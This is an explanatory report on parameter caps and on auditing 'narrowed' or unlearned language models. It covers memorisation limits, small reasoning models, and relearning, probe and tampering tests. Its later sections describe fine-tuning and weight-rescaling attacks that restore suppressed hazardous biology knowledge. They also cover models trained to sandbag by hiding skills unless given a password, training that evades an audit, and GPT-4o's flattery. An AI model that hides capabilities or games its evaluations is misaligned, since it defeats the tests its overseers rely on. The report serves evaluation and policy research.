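Size does limit how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the limit by training models from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so the researchers knew how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, for example, had 67,200 possible values, so recording one took about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200).

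The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a birth date takes up eight parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Irrelevant text took up much of this capacity. When only one training token in eight was useful and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the irrelevant text.

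Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated

memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − bits the trained model still needs to encode the strings

where N is the number of strings, S is their length in tokens and V is the number of possible tokens. As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters holds

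1,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 3.6 billion bits = 450 megabytes

At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, it holds 250 megabytes.

The rate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters, so the 450 megabytes is an extrapolation. It also reflects ordinary training, and a better training method might store more. The only firm limit is the size of the file. A billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes and can't contain more information than that.

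### Why skills take less room than facts

A model could learn to multiply three-digit numbers by storing every product. The 810,000 products, at about 20 bits each, would fill 4.5 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. Long multiplication gives the same answers with a short list of rules, and it also works for longer numbers. A model too small to store all the products might therefore still learn to multiply. Limited storage may even encourage a model to learn rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to pick up general patterns once there was more text than they could memorise.

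A fact such as the year a particular bridge opened has no such shortcut. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a test of 1,400 questions about facts of this kind, ranging from well-known ones to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li, of the company Pine AI, tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

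Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found that newer models recalled facts no more accurately than older ones of the same size. Accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If factual knowledge were being compressed into fewer parameters as fast as other abilities seem to be, the rise should have been about 1.3 points a month.

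### The Tiny Recursive Model

One of the smallest models to do well on a reasoning test has about 7 million parameters. The test, ARC-AGI, shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes a network, the Tiny Recursive Model, that has only two layers but runs many times on the same puzzle. It keeps a current answer *y* and a working state *z*, and updates them from the puzzle *x*:

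*z* ← f(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times

*y* ← f(*y*, *z*), once

The model repeats this cycle three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. The puzzle can therefore pass through the equivalent of 672 layers, although the network stores weights for only two.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with two tries at each. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the test.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
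|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

Training for these puzzles took about three days on four Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $600 at $2 per processor-hour. When the contest's organisers repeated the training, their model scored 40 and 6.2 per cent, according to *trm arc prize verification*. A version of the network trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus solved 87.4 per cent of new ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved none. Doubling the number of layers and halving the inner loop lowered that score to 79.5 per cent, probably because the larger network overfitted the small training set.

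The model is very narrow. It takes in a grid and returns a single grid, and it uses no language. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle. The design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even after it was trained on mazes.

The model's score also depends on help that isn't reflected in its parameter count. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the organisers' copy of the model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. It scored 40 per cent when its answer was chosen by a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, but 29.25 per cent with a single attempt. The model also receives a label for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero when the researchers supplied a wrong or blank one. They suggest that the label may retrieve a stored procedure for that puzzle, which the network then carries out.

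If so, the model needs more training before it can take on a new puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that an already trained copy scored 6.67 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after another 12,500 training steps on a contest's puzzles.

Every altered version of a puzzle has its own label, which is a list of 512 learned numbers. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 versions of each, the labels contain about 490 million numbers, which the headline figure of 7 million parameters evidently leaves out. A legal limit on parameters would have to specify whether these numbers count.

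Larger systems have since scored far higher than the tiny model on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent by the time ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, published its 2025 results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 per cent on a private set of puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) improved on the tiny model's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

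### VibeThinker and the small models of 2026

VibeThinker-1.5B, a language model from the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo, can attempt a much wider range of problems. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained mostly on mathematics. Their training raised that model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 4.3 to 74.4 per cent. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, scored 70.0 per cent.

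They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. Instead of keeping the version that was most often right first time, they kept those most likely to find a correct answer somewhere in several attempts, and averaged their weights. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each problem counted in proportion to

*w* = exp(−λ × D(*p* ‖ 0.5))

where *p* is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, D measures how far *p* is from one half, and λ sets how strongly that distance matters. The model therefore learned most from problems it solved about half the time.

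This training cost $7,800, compared with $294,000 for the equivalent stage of DeepSeek-R1. The $7,800 doesn't include pretraining the Qwen model, which the later training needed in order to work. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the result, since the Qwen model came out before the 2025 competition and Xu and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests.

The model's knowledge is much weaker than its mathematical performance would suggest. It scored 46.7 per cent on GPQA's science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small size may inherently limit a model's breadth of knowledge.

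A version with 3 billion parameters followed in June 2026. The table compares it with other models, using scores collected in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 77.5 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
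| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

Several models score so close to full marks on AIME that a tie there is weak evidence of equal ability in harder mathematics. On 400 olympiad-level problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.1. But VibeThinker-3B did well on new programming problems. In contests on the website LeetCode in April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed every test on the first try. A hospital can't assume that a 3-billion-parameter assistant is too small to write software.

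Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning compresses into a small core, while knowledge needs room for each fact. The GPQA column partly fits this, because the largest models score highest. However, Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than the original DeepSeek-R1, which is 168 times its size. GPQA questions require reasoning as well as facts, so better reasoning may make up for missing knowledge. Li's questions separate reasoning from knowledge more cleanly.

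### What a cap would allow two years later

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures models' ability per parameter. A model's density is the size at which a reference model would perform equally well, divided by the model's actual size. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Researchers at Tsinghua University found that the highest density among open models was growing exponentially. Li gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months, and *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives it as 3.3 months, based on 29 models.

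If density doubles every *d* months, a cap set today would, after *m* months, permit the ability of a present-day model with

equivalent size = cap × 2^(*m*/*d*)

For a cap of 3 billion parameters, two years gives the following results.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Equivalent size today |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 155-fold | 460 billion |
| 3.5 months | 116-fold | 350 billion |
| 11 months | 4.5-fold | 14 billion |

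The last row comes from Li's illustration of the law, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. A tenfold reduction in three years corresponds to a doubling time of about 11 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the reduction would have been more than a thousandfold. The example may understate the rate, since an even smaller model might also have matched the older one, but it shows how uncertain the rate is.

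The model size needed for a single skill can fall much faster. On AIME 2025, the size needed to score 70 per cent fell from 671 billion parameters to 1.5 billion in about ten months, partly because Xu and colleagues concentrated the smaller model's training on mathematics and programming, while the larger model, DeepSeek-R1, is a general one.

At the two faster rates, a regulator who wanted to keep ability constant would have to lower the cap from 3 billion parameters to between 19 and 26 million within two years. The trend can't continue forever, because a weight can hold only so much information. *Densing Law of LLMs* predicts that it will last for a considerable time, but notes that nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms, so density depends on the benchmarks chosen.

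For stored facts, however, Li found that the number a model can hold per parameter has barely improved over time, so a parameter cap set today should permit about the same amount of knowledge in two years.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, but it can work through a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The Tiny Recursive Model does something similar by looping. VibeThinker-1.5B could write up to 40,000 tokens per answer in its tests. Small models also cost less to run, so users can afford more attempts.

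Xu and colleagues used repeated attempts to improve VibeThinker-3B without changing its weights. The model solved each problem 32 times and listed five key claims from each solution. It then tried to refute each claim, and each solution received the score

*r* = (share of its claims that survived)⁵

A solution with one refuted claim out of five scores only 0.33. The program added up the scores of the solutions that reached each final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This raised the model's result on AIME 2025 from 91.4 to 96.7 per cent. Its GPQA result rose less, from 70.2 to 72.9, although it had much more room to improve. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored, unless that fact follows from others it did store.

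### Documents and teams of models

A model can look up facts it hasn't memorised. A billion parameters can memorise 450 megabytes, and a one-terabyte drive holds over 2,000 times as much. Li cites earlier work in which models failed to recall obscure facts but succeeded with retrieval. Abstracts in the prompt helped the filtered biology models in the same way, and a searchable library of theorems helped Goedel-Prover-V2.

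A small model needs some background knowledge to search a library effectively and interpret what it finds, so it would probably make poorer use of a specialist literature than a large model would. A developer who runs the model could refuse to connect it to documents, but a customer with the weights can connect it to anything.

A developer could also divide the knowledge among several models. A hundred models with 3 billion parameters each, trained on different subjects, could together memorise about 135 gigabytes at Morris and colleagues' rate. A short program could send each question to the right model. This arrangement resembles a mixture-of-experts model, and Li found that the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model predicts its factual knowledge better than the number in use at any moment.

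A rule that counted only the parameters in use would treat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, as a 3-billion-parameter model. Counting all the parameters avoids this, but the regulator then has to decide whether a hundred separate files run by one program are a single system. It is less clear that such a system could match a large model's skill at a problem that draws on many subjects, but Hyland and colleagues' warning about jointly assembled abilities also applies here.

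### The case for limiting size

Size is much easier to verify than the absence of a skill. An inspector with the file can count the weights in seconds, whereas showing that a model can't write software requires trying many prompts and then running a relearning test. Size is harder to verify without the file, because estimates from Li's questions are usually accurate only to within a factor of three in either direction, and a model that refuses to answer looks smaller than it is. Enforcing a size limit on closed models would therefore require access to their weights.

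The storage limit also holds under fine-tuning. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, more data did not raise the total a full model could memorise, so training it on a new subject would eventually displace something else. The effects of Exclusive Unlearning, by contrast, did not last through brief fine-tuning. A billion-parameter assistant with 16-bit weights can contain at most 2 gigabytes of information, however anyone retrains it at that size.

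Someone with the weights can make the model bigger, though, as Cao and colleagues did with Llama. The attacker would then have to train the larger model further, but could build on all of the small model's earlier training.

A small parameter count limits how much a model can know, but not which subjects it can know about. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could hold about a seventh of the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li compare with Wikipedia and the textbooks. That rules out expertise in everything, which matters if the danger comes from combining obscure facts from many fields without outside help. But a virology handbook would fit many times over, and fine-tuning could replace a medical AI assistant's knowledge of drugs with the handbook's contents.

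A cap on parameter count might be more effective if it applied to every model in the world. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B partly on solutions written by stronger teacher models. The densing law describes a period when developers of small models could learn from large ones, so the number of parameters needed for a given ability might fall more slowly if the large models did not exist. No experiment has tested this, and anyone who had kept copies of existing large models or their solutions could still use them.

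## Testing narrowed models for capabilities that remain

An inspector can check a model's size by counting its weights, but has to test the model to find out which skills it has lost. Asking ordinary questions is the easiest test and reveals the least. Testers can then try disguised prompts, read the model's internal activations, compress its weights and finally retrain it. Each of these steps can expose skills that the easier tests missed.

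### Questions and prompts

An exam shows whether a model answers direct questions, which is enough for a use claim, but even this simple test can go wrong. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, checked the tests that researchers use on models that work with images and text. In one popular benchmark, splitting the questions at random put duplicates in both the set to forget and the set to keep. A lenient scoring program hid what the models had memorised, and two coding errors removed the training signal while training appeared to run normally. Khan and colleagues fixed these faults before comparing 234 unlearned models.

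A model that fails a test may pass it when the questions are in a different format. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an earlier audit of a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. Changing the question format brought back some of the knowledge.

Testers can also have a program search for prompts that elicit a remaining capability, but it can't try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The search is therefore conclusive only if it finds a prompt that works.

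### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's internal states. For example, the probe might learn to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the model's state after reading the question. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the states contain information about the answers even though the model doesn't give them.

Probes can miss knowledge that a model still has. They do poorly on models treated with RMU, which scrambles internal states, yet people have extracted the knowledge from such models with jailbreaks. A probe reads only the states that one prompt produces, and a different prompt may produce states that reveal more of the knowledge.

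Probes can also appear to find knowledge that a model doesn't have. The tester trains a probe on examples labelled with the right answers, and the probe may learn the task from those examples. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) makes this objection to any audit that uses labelled examples of the forgotten material, including relearning tests. One remedy is to train the same probe on a control model that never saw the material. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the narrowed model is not evidence that the model remembers the material.

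Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, avoided labelled training examples by translating internal states into words. Their audit, J-Access, uses a linear map, estimated from ordinary text, that approximates what the later layers would do with a state from the middle of the network. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The tester asks about a forgotten person without naming them, keeps only the questions where the model doesn't give the name, and checks whether part of the name appears among the top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers. The share of questions where it does, A, gives the score:

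score = (A_unlearned − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in the control model.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public models, which other researchers had made with eight unlearning methods intended to remove knowledge of a group of fictional authors. In 85 per cent of the models, the authors' names were more accessible than in the control model. The median score was 0.69, which means the typical model had moved less than a third of the way towards resembling one never trained on the authors.

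Two models trained on the same data differ internally by chance, so internal differences don't always mean that knowledge remains. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore compares unlearned models with several independently retrained controls. The unlearned models differed from the controls more than the controls differed from one another, and recovered the lost information faster.

### Compressing the weights

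Developers often compress models by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values, which is called quantisation. This can accidentally undo unlearning. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which coarse rounding alone restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

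Rounding a model's weights involves no training, so any skill that appears afterwards must have been in the weights already, which makes a positive result unusually clear. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the skill is gone, because rounding cancels only small changes to the weights, and a method that made larger changes could still have left the skill intact.

Pruning can also reveal remaining capabilities. Che and colleagues found that models that regained lost knowledge after pruning also tended to reveal it in response to clever prompts. Pruning may therefore help testers identify models vulnerable to prompts they haven't thought of.

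### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining usually reveals the most, but it makes the tester's problem worse, since a lesson on the missing subject may teach the skill afresh. Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates the two. They first defined removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the finished weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the answer had been 1949. In symbols,

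I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, the weights don't help anyone guess the answer.

To test for this, the researchers needed facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of their sets consists of the years in which twentieth-century events took place. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of these facts, then randomly divided the facts into a training set, T, of 628 and a test set, V, of 157. They retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Since the years in T don't help the model work out those in V, if it can now date the events in V, the dates must have remained in its weights after unlearning. Zheng and colleagues used the same logic when they retrained a model on half of their invented people.

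The researchers measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods tested. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy to 25 per cent on material it was meant to keep, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

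The results were different for facts the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning it on invented people's birth years. RMU again hid most of these facts rather than removing them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 per cent. That is close to complete removal, because correct guesses count towards the rate, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent on V after training on T. Facts added by fine-tuning therefore seem easier to erase, so audits that use them, including the one with 398 models, may overstate how well unlearning works.

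The test can still miss hidden facts, because retraining on T might not recover V if the model stores each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case for the test by training a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining raised it to 83 per cent, so the test worked in this case.

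A more serious limit for narrowing is that the test needs separate facts. Deeb and Roger say that it doesn't cover skills such as coding, since practice with one program also helps with the next. For a medical assistant, the test could show whether a programming library's function names are still in the weights, but not whether the assistant has lost the ability to program.

### Sixteen training steps

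Che and colleagues compared a wider range of methods by testing 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made nearly all of these versions themselves, using eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Five of the attacks searched for prompts, and six changed the model's internal states or weights. For five of the unlearning methods, the table shows the version that best balanced forgetting with general ability. The biology scores are percentages on the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25. The last column rates the quality of long answers on general subjects out of 100.

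| Version | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 13 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the score of the version with circuit breakers, although a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that this version had almost no knowledge of the subject. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

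TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, held up best. But it ruined the model's answers to general questions, so a developer could hardly sell the result.

The comparison had no control model, so part of the gain could be new learning, though learning from so few examples can't explain much of it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are about the same size, resisted 10,000 training steps.

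Fine-tuning also helps predict whether prompts can bring back a skill. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models against a separate set of prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the other researchers. A company making an as-shipped claim should therefore run a relearning test even if its customers will never see the weights. If fine-tuning doesn't restore the skill, a prompt is less likely to, though the five exceptions show that this isn't certain.

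### Which of the 398 models held up

Song and colleagues retrained some of their 398 models on facts about some of the forgotten authors, then tested each model on facts about others. They gave the control model the same training. They counted a fact as revived if the match between the model's answer and the correct one reached half of the original model's level.

After retraining, one version made with gradient difference regained only 2.5 per cent of the tested facts, and one made with RMU regained none. A separate test, which transplants internal states between models, had found almost no trace of the facts in these versions. It had found much more in other versions made with the same two methods, and retraining those revived 80 and 69.5 per cent of the facts. The settings therefore matter as much as the method, and an inspector needs to test each finished model.

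These are the best unlearning results in the recent audits, but they come from an easy case. The facts were about invented authors, and the models had learned them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from pretraining would be harder to remove.

The internal score predicted how quickly a model would recover, and models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the score did no better than chance at predicting which facts would return.

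A developer also cannot use the score as a training target. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower it, the median fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect. A regulator that published its exact audit could expect developers to produce the same result, deliberately or not, so it should withhold at least some of the tests until the model is finished.

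### Fifty steps against five thousand

Testers often report relearning results as a number of training steps, which means little without a comparison. In a hypothetical case, testers retrain a narrowed medical assistant on code, and after 50 steps it scores 50 per cent on a programming test. They then train a control model the same way.

If the control model takes 5,000 steps to learn programming, the narrowed model's 50 steps are a hundredth of that, and its programming ability was only suppressed. If the control model takes 60 steps, the ratio is 0.83, so narrowing removed most of what could be removed, and programming is easy to teach to a model of this kind. Recovery in 50 steps counts against the company's cost claim in both cases, but a better narrowing method would help only in the first.

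Steps aren't even a fixed unit, because one step might process eight examples or five hundred. Tokens or computation are better measures.

### Running a relearning test

Before seeing any results, the tester must set the level of skill that counts as recovery, such as 50 per cent on a programming test whose questions don't appear in the training material. The test should measure the skill itself. A low score before retraining is a poor guide to recovery, as the chess models showed, and so is a high loss. Glarou and Jaggi trained two small models that differed in how the training program kept its records of past gradients. One ended with a loss on medical papers 0.47 above an ordinary model's, and the other 10.99 above it. Both then needed about 1.6 times as much medical text as a filtered model to catch up.

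The tester then looks for the easiest way to restore the skill. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, the model breaks down. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result for each model. They also tested a model whose developers had made it resistant to fine-tuning. When they searched longer over learning rates and training times, that model did as well on the forgotten facts as the original model did after fine-tuning.

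Developers have little reason to search this hard for weaknesses in their own methods. They often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best defence withstood only several hundred training steps in outside testing.

A control model that never learned the capability needs the same search as the narrowed model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows why. In one experiment, researchers taught a very small language model a task and then removed it by unlearning. The model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the task, while a control that had never learned it took 75, so the skill appeared to be gone. The researchers then rescaled some of the weights of one unlearned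 model without changing any of its outputs, and its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. That is a third of the control's time, but the control was not rescaled and was also worse at the material both models were meant to keep.

The same paper uses rescaling to challenge the result of O'Brien and colleagues. After 293 steps of training on biology questions, their filtered model answered 45 per cent of new questions correctly, and the unfiltered model answered 60 per cent correctly. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54 per cent. The paper suggests that filtering may give little or no protection once testers use rescaling.

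That claim goes further than the evidence. Only the filtered model got the speed-up in this comparison, and a gap of six points remained. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full benchmark, so some of the gain may come from a test-taking trick. The runs were also short and used plain gradient descent, for which the effect of rescaling is easiest to predict. But the experiment shows that the amount of training needed to recover a capability can depend on how a developer happens to write down the weights, so testers now have to try different ways of writing them.

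Fair comparisons between narrowing methods also need matched starting points. If one model's score rises from 30 to 50 per cent during retraining and another's rises from 40 to 50, the second model's smaller rise doesn't mean it forgot more thoroughly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves each model repeatedly during unlearning and compares versions with nearly the same score. At matched scores, models made with the paper's added technique still recovered less than models made without it.

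The tester can then report

ratio = lowest recovery cost found for the narrowed model / lowest cost found for the control model

with both costs in tokens or computation. The report should also give the two costs themselves, the methods and learning rates tried, how much the results varied between repeated runs, and how well the narrowed model still does its job. If the skill never returned, the report should say how much training the testers tried before they stopped.

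Even with a ratio close to 1, recovery may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues note.

### When there is no control model

Most relearning tests with proper controls use small models, because a control for a large model requires repeating its pretraining without the unwanted data. O'Brien and colleagues' models are a rare exception, though they are still far smaller than the best models of 2026. When the unwanted knowledge is about fictional authors, a control takes little compute, because the researcher only has to repeat a short fine-tuning run.

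It isn't clear what control to use for a narrowed assistant. For a medical assistant, the control should have learned only medicine and ordinary language, but nobody has trained such a model. A developer could instead train a control on everything except programming, but would then need another control for law, another for Portuguese, and so on.

If the skill consists of facts, a tester without a control can use separate facts, as Deeb and Roger did. The tester can also train pairs of small models, one with the unwanted data and one without, and project the result to the full size. But Marosi and Antal's predictions of how hard recovery would be worked poorly for whole subjects, so a projection for programming would be little better than a guess.

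Some developers don't run the test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that the field has no standard procedure, which makes existing results hard to compare.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these tests become harder if a model deliberately performs badly, which is called sandbagging. A company that needs a certificate of narrowness could train its model to fail tests for capabilities it still has. Shallow unlearning might have the same effect by accident.

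Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

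In the first round, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. Probes worked better than prompts, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered false positives.

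In the second round, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. However, the training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. An inspector could therefore use training to find out whether the assistant can write software, but would need a control model to show that someone had hidden the skill.

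Taylor and colleagues warn that skills locked behind a password may be easier to restore than skills a model hides for its own reasons. Training sandbagging models on other tests, where they had not underperformed, failed to bring out the hidden skill. The tester has to suspect a particular skill and have at least one example of it.

### Sampling everything else

A narrowed model is supposed to have lost everything outside its domain, and nobody can list everything. Suppose a tester had such a list anyway, picked *m* skills from it at random and found that none had survived. If a share *p* of the skills on the list had survived, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

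*p* ≈ 3 / *m*

If 300 tests found no surviving skills, the tester could say that no more than about 1 per cent of the skills on the list had survived. On a list of 10,000 skills, that could still leave 100, which might include the one that matters.

Real samples of skills are worse, because testers choose skills they can think of and have tests for. The model that Sasaki and colleagues narrowed to medicine could still answer a question about nuclear fusion, which few people would have thought to check. Testing each skill also takes 36 training runs, with six learning rates and three repeats for both the narrowed model and a control, so testing 300 skills would take 10,800 runs.

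A safety inspector can reduce the problem by starting from a list of harms, which is much shorter than a list of skills. A company can then honestly claim that its medical assistant has lost a named set of dangerous abilities, but the claim that it can do nothing except medicine would remain untested.

Training on one subject can also restore skills in others. A hundred theorem-proving traces restored one model's general tool use, and four hundred everyday instructions brought back another's harmful answers. A tester who retrains a model only on code may therefore miss that training on some other subject would restore its programming ability more easily. It makes sense to fine-tune the model on a broad mixture of harmless text and then run all the tests again. Che and colleagues included fine-tuning on Wikipedia text among their attacks for a similar reason.

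### What failed attempts can prove

Suppose testers try twelve ways to restore the assistant's programming ability, and the best brings it to 20 per cent on the test. That score is only a lower bound on the capability that remains in the model, because a thirteenth method might bring it to 60 per cent. A more successful method would raise the lower bound, but failed attempts, however many, don't establish an upper bound.

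With costs, the inequality runs the other way:

true recovery cost ≤ lowest cost the testers found

If the successful method that used the least data took 80 million tokens of code, an attacker needs no more than that and may need far fewer. A company would therefore be wrong to promise that an attacker needs at least 80 million tokens.

Measurements of the resources needed to recover a capability can still be useful evidence of safety, since people rely on this kind of evidence elsewhere. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled person using listed tools. The rating doesn't prove that no faster method exists, but buyers trust it because the testers were competent and tried hard, and because a new technique would lead to a new rating.

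A company could make the same kind of statement about a model: "In December 2026, an outside team with the weights and a budget of 500 million tokens tried these nine methods. The method that needed the fewest tokens took 80 million, and the control model took 95 million." This statement describes a past test, so it stays true even if someone later finds a better method. But it becomes less useful as a prediction as methods improve, so the company would need to repeat the test regularly and for every new version of the model.

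Repeating the test helps most when the developer can still act on the result. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading its weights more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. If testers later find a cheap way to restore a skill in a model like that, the developer can correct its claim that the skill was removed, but the downloaded copies will stay in use.
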